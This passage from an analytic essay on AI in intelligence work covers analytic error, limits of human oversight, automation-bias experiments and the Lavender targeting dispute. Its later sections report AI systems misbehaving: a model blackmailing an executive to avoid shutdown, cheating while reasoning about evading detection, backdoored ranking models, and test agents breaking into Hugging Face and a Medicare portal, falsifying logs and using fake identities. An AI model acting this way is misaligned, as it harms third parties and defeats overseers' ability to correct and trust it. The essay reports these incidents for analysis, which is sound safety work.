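The assumption can also change how analysts interpret the evidence. Analysts who are sure that the neighbour won't attack may explain every troop movement as an exercise. They would then expect such movements just as often in peace as before a war, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and thirty reports do not change the estimate. To the analysts, this looks like careful work, since they have considered every report and found an explanation for it.

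American analysts did something similar over Able Archer. They had evidence that some Soviet units had raised their readiness, and they assumed that the units they knew nothing about had not. Software can easily repeat this error if a programmer sets it to record missing data as "normal". Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, knew that the idea of an American strike was preposterous, so he found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders, who didn't know what he knew, feared one.

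Reagan was less sure. In June 1984, when the intelligence community was still divided, the CIA's director sent him a memorandum listing a "rather stunning array of indicators" of Soviet activity. According to the National Security Archive (2013), Reagan concluded that the Soviets might be scared of the United States and said he would like to discuss it with them in person. His response is a reason to show decision-makers some of the evidence as well as the conclusion, although a president has time to read it for very few subjects.

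In an automated system, the equivalent of the conceptzia could be a sentence in a prompt, a threshold, or a pattern the model learned from old data. If the neighbour has held exercises near the border every autumn for thirty years, a model trained on those years will probably classify the thirty-first build-up as an exercise. Several agencies may also use the same model. The mistaken belief behind Israel's error in 1973 was widely held, but separate human teams can at least form separate beliefs. If all 18 American intelligence organisations start from the same summary, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

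The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended that, on questions this important, analysts stop forcing a single conclusion and instead describe each major explanation, estimate its probability, and estimate the harm if the government wrongly rejected it. In 1984, an analyst could reasonably have thought that Soviet talk of war was propaganda, but dismissing real fear would have been much more dangerous than taking propaganda seriously, because the United States might have gone on holding exercises that looked like preparations for an attack. The board also wanted a list of future events that would show that a judgment needed to change. Software could produce these explanations, estimates and lists as easily as a single figure such as "12 percent", if its users asked for them.

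### Whether AI can reduce analytic error

There is a good case that AI could prevent some of these mistakes. A human analyst can read a few hundred reports a day, so a service that relies on people has to ignore most of what it collects. A model can read far more of it, in many languages, and might find the one report that contradicts the rest. It could compare every sentence of a draft with the original document and flag omissions such as a missing "his cousin heard". It could also search for reports with a common origin, or recalculate an estimate with one source removed to show how much the estimate depends on that source. A model can also write the case against the prevailing view every morning, which in 1973 would have required someone willing to risk their career by arguing for weeks that the conceptzia was wrong.

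AI systems are also easier to examine than people. Graves points out that an agency can copy a model, test it at scale and study its training data, none of which is possible with an analyst. An agency could give a model the same evidence in twenty different orders to check whether the order changes the answer.

The published evidence that AI has improved intelligence analysis is thin. One example is Sable Spear, a 2019 operation against illicit Chinese fentanyl trafficking, in which AI searched unclassified data for the companies and people involved. ExecutiveBiz quotes Brian Drake, then the DIA's director of AI, saying that this would have been impossible without AI. He may well be right, but the account doesn't include how many innocent companies the AI flagged or how many guilty ones it missed. Finding traffickers in a mass of records also differs from judging what a government intends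 to do. Ellis's and Ratcliffe's reported remarks contain no error rates either.

An agency could measure the effect without waiting for a war. It could give half of a group of analysts the AI tools, ask everyone for probabilities on the same questions, and score the answers when the outcomes are known. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no war comes, an estimate of 34 percent scores 0.12, while the 98 percent estimate that results from double counting scores 0.96.

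Wars are too rare for such a trial, so most of the questions would have to concern ordinary events, such as whether an exercise will end on schedule. Tools that help with those questions might still fail when a neighbouring country does something it has never done before. Past crises would be a poor substitute, because a model trained on historical accounts has already been exposed to the outcomes, such as the outbreak of war on 6 October 1973.

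## What human oversight consists of and how it weakens

The CIA's assurance that people will keep making the important decisions could describe several arrangements. An official might write an AI agent's instructions and then leave it alone, approve each of its actions, or review them a month later. These are all forms of human oversight, but they catch different mistakes, and automation weakens them in different ways.

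### Five forms of oversight

Oversight begins when someone sets the goal and the limits. A minister's intelligence service might tell an AI agent to find out whether a neighbouring country is moving troops by rail, to use only public sources and to stop after a week. The official who writes these instructions has to know what the minister wants, what the law allows and how the agent is likely to interpret the words. The work may take days, but the service does it only once per operation, so it doesn't get harder when agents are faster, though it does when they are more independent, because the official has to foresee more situations. A human officer who found a ministry server with no password would probably ask headquarters whether it counted as a public source, while an AI agent might open it without asking.

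Limits on single actions can also fail to control the combined effect of thousands of them. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) raises this problem in military targeting, where software can increase the number of lawful targets that an army finds and attacks. In espionage, a rule that lets officers approach any foreign official who seems unhappy at work does limited damage if they can manage five approaches a year, but it could cause a diplomatic crisis if an AI agent makes five hundred in a week.

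Approving individual actions requires more detailed knowledge. The reviewer has to understand what an action will do, why the agent proposes it and what happens if it goes wrong. This can take from a minute to a day. Automation produces many more proposals, and the agent usually writes the explanations for its own proposals.

A supervisor who watches the system and can stop it must recognise a bad action in time, but doesn't have to understand every action. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes a demanding list of conditions from the scholar Elke Schwarz: the supervisor needs training and enough information about the target, the system and the situation, the system has to be predictable and well tested, and there must be time to act. An agent may act too fast for a supervisor to step in, and its bad actions can look just like its normal ones. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak,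 Microsoft confirmed in February 2026 that a bug had let its Copilot assistant summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite labels meant to prevent this. Summarising emails was the assistant's job, so to a supervisor it would have seemed to be working as usual. Stopping a system can also do harm, since an agent that shuts down halfway through an intrusion may leave its tools on the target's computers.

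Checking afterwards can take days or weeks. The inspector needs a complete record of what the system did, what information it acted on and who instructed it. Automation can help, because software can log everything it does, which human spies rarely do. But nobody can read a log of several million entries without other software to summarise it, and then the inspector has to trust that software. The check also comes too late to prevent whatever went wrong.

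Courts and legislatures review the work from outside. To do so, they have to know that a programme exists, what the law requires of it, and enough about the technology to ask difficult questions. Their reviews often take months or years, but a service can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon, so the system a committee investigated may no longer exist by the time the committee reports.

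### How many actions people can review

Suppose an intelligence service's AI agents propose 5,000 actions a day, and a proper review of each takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 833 hours. Twenty reviewers working eight hours each have 160 hours. If they review every action, they have about 1 minute 55 seconds for each, with no breaks.

| What the service can do | What this means in practice |
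|---|---|
| Propose fewer actions | The agents stop at 960 a day, a cut of 81 percent |
| Hire more staff | The service needs 105 reviewers instead of 20 |
| Review a sample | Reviewers check 960 actions, and 4,040 go ahead unseen |
| Approve in name only | Reviewers click "approve" on all 5,000 in under two minutes each |

Hiring is unattractive because saving staff is one of the reasons to automate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting tool called the Maven Smart System to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. A commander who has saved that many staff will be reluctant to add many back.

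Sampling works well for detecting common faults. If 50 of the 5,000 actions are harmful, a random sample of 960 will catch about 10 of them. The other 40 or so will go ahead, but the service will almost certainly learn that day that it has a problem. However, sampling will usually miss a rare disaster. If only one of the 5,000 actions would start a diplomatic crisis, the reviewers will miss it about four times in five.

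A service can improve on random sampling by reviewing the dangerous actions first. If 300 of the 5,000 are irreversible, the reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each of those, or 100 hours in total, and still have time to check 360 of the others. This requires somebody to pick out the 300 first. Dotterrer and colleagues would like agents to flag the decisions they are unsure of, but call this an unsolved design problem. Such flags would also miss the decisions an agent is confidently wrong about.

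Reviewers could also approve plans instead of actions. If the 5,000 actions belong to 100 operations, the same 20 people have 96 minutes for each operation, which is enough for a serious discussion. But agents make a new plan after each result, so an approved plan limits an agent only if separate software blocks actions outside it.

If a service rejects all these options, human approval will exist in name only, probably without anyone having decided that it should. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that human judgment may become merely procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. The numbers can be much worse than in the example. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had 1.5 million agent accounts within days. About 17,000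 people controlled these agents, which is nearly 90 agents per person. Someone who spent eight hours a day only on overseeing them could give each agent about five minutes.

### How people use machine advice

Reviewers with plenty of time may still review badly. They may accept a machine's output against their own judgment or the evidence (automation bias), or reject good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion).

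In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

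People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

These figures include changes made after both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes. Much of that reliance may have been sensible. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to listen to an adviser. Participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong. This is a bad sign for Vinci's plan to have senior analysts check the work of machines, since those analysts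 would get less practice doing the work themselves.

Training might help people reject wrong AI advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. On the easier tasks, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group did so at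 nearly the same rate for both.

The comparison doesn't establish that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, they took the test three years after the public did, and West Point selects its students. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

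Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates how much people distrust AI, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The calculation uses about as many trials as the total number of easier trials with AI advice.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of distrust. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate them more thoughtfully, but Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which too much explanation overloaded operators. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations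 of decisions about lethal force and found signs that people sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight.

Soldiers therefore seem less trusting of machines than critics of military AI fear, at least in experiments. But participants in an experiment know they are being studied, and they make only a few decisions with a system that is new to them. A reviewer in an intelligence service may have approved 10,000 of an agent's proposals without seeing a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, oversight will weaken as systems become more reliable. The aircraft experiments also could not measure what happens when a system fails to raise an alarm. This may be the more important failure in counterintelligence, because when a defensive system misses a spy, its supervisor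 has nothing to review.

A person's involvement doesn't always improve a decision. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The opposite happened in 2003, when errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame the machines, the operators, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

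### Lavender

The best-known dispute about nominal approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. The passage also mentions reports suggesting that operators approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

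The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of an association of Jewish lawyers, only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. This may be true, but a commander can make that decision in 20 seconds, so it doesn't answer the complaint that human review is too brief.

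Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required. If so, the critics were wrong to focus on the speed of review, because the failure would be in the limits commanders set, and slower approval would not fix it. If commanders accepted any name that the software correctly rated as 80 percent likely to be a militant, a reviewer could spend an hour confirming that each name met the rule, and one approved name in five would still be wrong.

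Twenty people could have spent ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 39 working days. If the reviews did take 20 seconds, the number of names didn't force them to be that short. Someone decided how many reviewers to use, or how soon the army needed the results.

### The control deficit

Dotterrer and colleagues, at the Army Cyber Institute, use the term "control deficit" for the growing gap between what AI agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. They argue that the gap persists because four problems make one another worse.

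Automated defenders for military networks are weak because they usually learn in simulators that give them complete information about the network, while a real defender sees only part of it, often late. Many also need retraining when the network changes size. Operators can't tell why a defender acts as it does, so they distrust it, and their organisation delays using it. Officials then lack the experience to write good rules, and without those rules, advances in AI reach opponents as easily as anyone else. When opponents use agents, the organisation comes under pressure to deploy its own defender, which still has all its original faults.

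This explains how a service could come to depend on a system that its staff don't trust. But the evidence for the whole cycle is limited. Dotterrer and colleagues based their analysis, which they describe as interpretive, on published studies and three months of weekly discussions among military researchers.

Some parts of the cycle are also less certain than others. Distrust is the correct response to weak technology, and becomes a problem only if it lasts after the technology improves. Officials can get experience from exercises and from low-risk work such as translation, so they don't have to deploy a dangerous system to learn about it. Unreliable agents also constrain opponents, though Dotterrer and colleagues assume that opponents face no comparable constraints. Opponents may face fewer legal limits, but the operators of GTG-1002 had to cope with an agent that invented findings, and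 a state that acts on such findings harms itself.

### Whether speed forces people out

Vinci argued that a service that routes everything through people will fall behind one that doesn't. Recent wars give this some support. Kahn and colleagues write that in the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take.

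In that account, though, commanders still made the decisions. The time savings came from earlier steps, and a service can use that time for more review as well as for acting sooner. Writing about nuclear weapons in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) worry that fighting at machine speed, combined with automation bias, could cause unintended escalation, but they also think well-designed automation could give leaders more time in a crisis.

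Much espionage is also slow. A case officer may spend months on a recruitment, and an agent that reads a ministry's mail for two years loses almost nothing by waiting ten minutes for permission to open another mailbox. GTG-1002's operators could pause for days and resume. Operators can usually give a collector a standing order to stop and ask when something unexpected happens, though it may lose its access by stopping.

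Speed is easier to justify in counterintelligence, because an intruder who is copying files may finish in seconds. The urgent response is to close the connection, which is easy to undo. Decisions that are harder to reverse, such as expelling a diplomat or accusing an employee of spying, can nearly always wait a day. Warning of an attack is the hardest case because a decision may be both urgent and irreversible, but it is a small part of intelligence work and not representative of the rest.

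Automation increases the number of operations as well as their speed, which weakens the argument that slow operations leave time for human decisions. Suppose each operation needs one important decision a week, and each decision takes an hour. A service with 50 operations needs two people to make these decisions. With 5,000 operations, it needs 125 people working 40 hours a week, even if each operation is as slow as before. A service that wants to spy on more targets may therefore remove people from decisions, even when each operation is slow enough for a person to make them.

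### How secrecy narrows outside checks

A court can act only if somebody brings a case. An employee who is refused a promotion after an automated alarm may never learn about the alarm, and a foreign official whose mail an agent has read won't usually know enough to complain. Legislators on an intelligence committee may see secret material, but they can't show it to an independent engineer who lacks a clearance, and they may not know which questions to ask without an engineer's help.

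Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding ordinary mistakes. Kahn and colleagues published the number of trials behind their results, so readers can question how they measured algorithm aversion. Nobody outside an intelligence service can question how it measured a classified system's error rate, and the people inside with enough access to do so may have built or bought the system.

Government inspectors with access to secret files can overcome part of this problem. The audit of the FBI's defences against digital surveillance and the review of the Soviet war scare were both released with passages blacked out. But the war-scare review came about six years after the analysis it criticised and was not released for another 25 years, and an automated system could repeat a mistake every day during delays that long.

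Intelligence services might gain from more outside review. In an October 2023 survey by Lushenko, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges said they trusted AI for high-level military decisions more when it came with some human control and with regulation, particularly international regulation. The survey did not test whether officers catch errors. But if Dotterrer and colleagues are right that distrust delays the adoption of useful systems, a service that keeps all its checks secret may be making its own staff less willing to use those systems.

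## When an AI system acts beyond its instructions

Limits, reviewers and logs are easier to design for an AI system that sticks to its job. But a system inside an intelligence service might misuse the files and tools its users gave it, and an agent sent to collect information might break into computers unrelated to its task. Evidence of insider misuse comes mostly from staged tests. Real break-ins happened several times in 2026, although the agents belonged to AI companies and a government testing institute, not to intelligence services.

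### The model as an insider

Graves argues that an AI system's misuse of its access is a counterintelligence problem. Her claim doesn't cover every AI failure, since invented answers are a problem of accuracy and vulnerability to outside hackers is a problem of security. Counterintelligence becomes relevant when a system, like some of an agency's human employees, is hard to inspect and has trusted access, some freedom in how to use it and enough influence to shape what the agency believes.

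Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence. Routine monitoring never caught him, and the FBI identified him only after a Russian source supplied evidence. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means, and his colleagues missed the warning signs or explained them away. Graves thinks both men succeeded because they understood how their employers checked on staff and so could influence what the checks found.

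Her closest analogy for AI is Kim Philby, a British MI6 officer and Soviet spy who rose to run the section that worked against Soviet intelligence. Philby stole secrets, but he also influenced what Britain and the United States believed about the Soviet Union. A model that helps draft an agency's assessments could similarly distort what the agency believes without passing a secret to anyone.

One objection is that comparing models to spies attributes motives to them. Investigators who suspect a colleague look for debts, grudges and hidden loyalties. A model has none of these, and people looking for a traitor could easily overlook a badly written instruction. Graves agrees that models don't betray anyone for money, ideology or ego, but she says the issue is whether the agency can see what the model does with its access, whatever the reason.

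This answers the objection, but it also makes her examples less useful as a guide to detection. A Russian source could expose Hanssen because Moscow was running him, and Ames's finances exposed him because Moscow was paying him. A model that goes wrong by itself has no foreign handler and receives no payments, so it could not be caught in either way.

The lesson about monitoring carries over better. Anthropic has built a tool that translates some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Graves reports that Claude Mythos Preview once cheated on a training task while, according to the tool, its internal activity included reasoning about how to avoid detection. Its written answer alone might not have revealed this. Nobody can get even this partial view of a human officer's thoughts. Graves concludes that an agency that can inspect its models will find it hard to justify not doing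 so.

### The blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tested 16 leading models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, in similar situations. According to Graves, most showed some tendency to blackmail, and in other scenarios models leaked confidential information.

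The researchers invented the deadline and the affair, and put the evidence of both where the model would read it. The tests therefore establish that models can behave this way under pressure, but not how often they would in a real office. Anthropic recently said that Claude behaved this way because it had learned from stories in which an AI resists being turned off, and the scene resembled one of them. Graves accepts that the scenario was engineered and thinks a classified model probably won't blackmail anyone. But she worries that other material from the internet, such as false reports or endless predictions of doom, could distort a model's analysis in less dramatic ways.

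In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the blackmail rate of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was "near zero". There is some reason to think the improvement is real. Anthropic found that training models on examples of good behaviour barely helped, while teaching them the reasons for it worked far better, which suggests the models learned more than how to pass one test.

However, a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Anthropic's translation tool suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview recognised tests more often than their written answers showed. This doesn't refute the figure for Sonnet 4.5, which is a different model, but it makes any low score on a staged test less reassuring. Blackmail is also a conspicuous form of misuse, and a model that quietly leaves out reports could still score zero for blackmail on this test.

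### Tampering before installation

An opponent could also deliberately make a model misbehave. Suppose the minister's service is about to install a model that ranks incoming reports. The neighbour might get access to the model first, through an employee of the company that trains it, a contractor who adapts it or the website that distributes it. The neighbour then trains the model to work normally unless a report names the general who commands the invasion force, in which case the model ranks the report near the bottom.

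Ordinary testing would probably miss this. If one report in a million names him, a test on 10,000 reports has about a 1 percent chance of including his name. Once the service is processing a million reports a day, his name will come up about once a day, but an analyst could notice only that one report ranked low.

The service could check whether anybody had altered the model on the way by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, with the one the company published. The fingerprints would still match if an employee had corrupted the model before the company calculated its fingerprint.

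There appears to be no public case of a state doing this to an intelligence service. But in July 2026 intruders got into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a website that distributes models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with its public models, though a state that broke in for that purpose might have tried to alter them.

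A tampered model does have a foreign handler, so Graves's comparison with Hanssen fits this case better. A human source inside the neighbour's service could expose the model, as a Russian source exposed Hanssen.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents from OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with the usual safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Faults in the test made some of their tasks impossible.

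*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

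Hugging Face later concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test answers, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they wrote to each other that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers in the intended way, and they looked for a way to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built such a check. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked an uninvolved company largely because they were wrong about how OpenAI would grade them.

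An intelligence agent could make a similar mistake about what its service wants. If it wrongly concluded that a report needed confirmation from a secret document, it might break into an ally's ministry to get one.

The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, all small in scale. This is the best evidence for Graves's point about monitoring, because the agents were tampering with the records their supervisors would use to check on them. It also weakens the case for relying on logs to review an AI agent's actions afterwards, unless the agent can't alter them.

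OpenAI received warnings before the break-in. An alert on 27 June led staff to agents using an internal server as a message board, but staff decided the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of that server. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, a day before agents got onto the internet. Incident responders had not understood how important the message board was.

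Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to sort its security alerts, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarms went off again on 19 July, after agents had moved deeper into OpenAI's systems. The next day the two companies compared the passwords and other credentials they had found and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

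Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment for the investigation apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removal. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

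### The Medicare portal and other public websites

Agents also went beyond their instructions on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicine tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then retrieved non-public files from a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament.

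Nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion. OpenAI had found it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs, but waited until 10 September to report it by emailing a public mailbox for security tips. The message sat there for almost 36 hours, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that 84 days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's email.

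Whether this was a hack is disputed. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the site's own code sent visitors to an entry point that needed no password. The files the agent wrote to the server might have been charts that the site made for any visitor. Information Age's later account makes this innocent explanation less likely. OpenAI said in an email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of its program files and settings, and had created a small test file. The Australian agency then confirmed that the site had a vulnerability. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

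The agents' conduct elsewhere is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Martin reports that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found OpenAI agents using real attack techniques in May and June while trying to retrieve ordinary data. The American targets were Data USA and the University of New Mexico's digital library. OpenAI said much of this overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

OpenAI's agents also left roughly 17,000 messages for one another on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted directions to a backup page, according to Fortune (2026). Outside researchers exposed the activity in September, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed it. The Express Tribune (2026) describes such behaviour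 as closer to spam than to hacking, but the agents' job did not include posting on other people's websites.

### Intrusions during Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations. The instructions said the models had no internet access and were attacking a simulation, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the tests, had left the models connected.

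The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but kept going, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that the internet was a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against concluding from three unrelated incidents that newer models behave better.

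The earliest of these intrusions took place in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three intrusions by the next day. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, having deliberately given its agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless,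 but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

This resembles the early work of a case officer, who researches a target and makes contact under a false name. Nobody had asked the agent to do it, but its instructions didn't forbid it, and in some runs they wrongly implied that the agent had to go outside the exercise to succeed. AISI can't yet say how far the agent treated the maintainer as part of a fictional scenario.

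AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the disclosure on 4 August. The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that Google has also said its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during tests in May. It also names Meta among the companies admitting such cases.

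### Who noticed, and whether anyone suspected a state

| Case | When the agents acted (2026) | Who noticed | When victims learned who was responsible | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare website | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 11 September, when staff read the email | 23 September |
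| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July, for the two it reached | 30 July |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI, and the maintainer who refused the code | After AISI's investigation began | 4 August |

No victim appears to have said publicly that it at first suspected a state. This is weak evidence about how victims would react to an unexplained intrusion, because most of them learned about the intrusion and its source at the same time. The main exception, Hugging Face, spent several days investigating an unknown attacker and reported the attack to the police, but its disclosure named no suspect.

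Fortune (2026) reports that whenever the AI agents issued a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A Hugging Face employee took this as a sign that they weren't trying to break anything. But an intelligence service preparing for later sabotage might also simulate its commands first, and a government that found such traces in a military network could blame a rival for an accident.

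Identifying OpenAI as the agents' owner depended on OpenAI's help. It contacted Hugging Face, and each company had evidence the other needed. A state would be less likely to contact the operator of a foreign network that its agent had entered without being instructed to.

### How far the cases apply to espionage

These incidents occurred in company tests and training runs and one government safety test, not in state intelligence operations, so they cannot establish how often an intelligence service's agents would exceed their orders. The published rates also vary widely. Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. AISI counted failed attempts and deliberately gave its agents internet access, which probably explains part of the gap. A service that started 1,000 runs a day would have an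 incident about every three weeks at Anthropic's rate and about 80 a day at AISI's.

How often a system acts beyond its instructions also depends on the model. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35.

The companies point out that their tests were unlike normal use, because they had switched off safeguards that customers can't. This is much less reassuring about espionage than about customer use, because an intelligence service would also want an agent that doesn't refuse to break into computers, keeps trying when a task seems impossible and can use the open internet. OpenAI had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack to persist and to work with other agents, and an agent that collects intelligence needs to do both.

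A service could give its agents clearer limits than these tests did, but that would not have been enough in every case. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had said which systems were off limits. But many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and joined it anyway, and Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company.

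The cases offer less evidence of disloyalty. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and OpenAI attributes its agents' actions to their attempts to solve the test. An agent can still harm its employer without having a goal of its own. OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator-level control of part of its cloud infrastructure. In an intelligence service, an agent that broke into a restricted archive to finish a report could expose the names of human sources, even if finishing the report was its only aim.

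Outsiders would also be less likely to hear about such an incident. Anthropic and AISI published accounts of their own incidents within about a week of finding them, while OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki until researchers exposed it. The Australian government learned about the Medicare intrusion only because the agent's owner reported it, and a foreign intelligence service would have strong reasons not to report its own agent's intrusion.

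## How automated espionage can escalate

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its networks has to work out what the agent was doing, who sent it and how to respond. A mistake about any of these could turn a spying operation into a confrontation. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is accidental when a state does something it didn't intend, perhaps because a machine failed or the state doesn't fully control its forces. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose without knowing that the act crosses a rival's red line.

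An AI agent can cause both accidental and inadvertent escalation. The escalation is accidental if the agent breaks into a computer that its intelligence service never meant it to touch, much as companies' agents strayed in 2026. It is inadvertent if the agent breaks into the intended computer and the owner mistakes this for the start of an attack. No state seems to have publicly blamed a military crisis on an autonomous intelligence system, so the concern rests on argument, simulation, and some older incidents in which people did the hacking.

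### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

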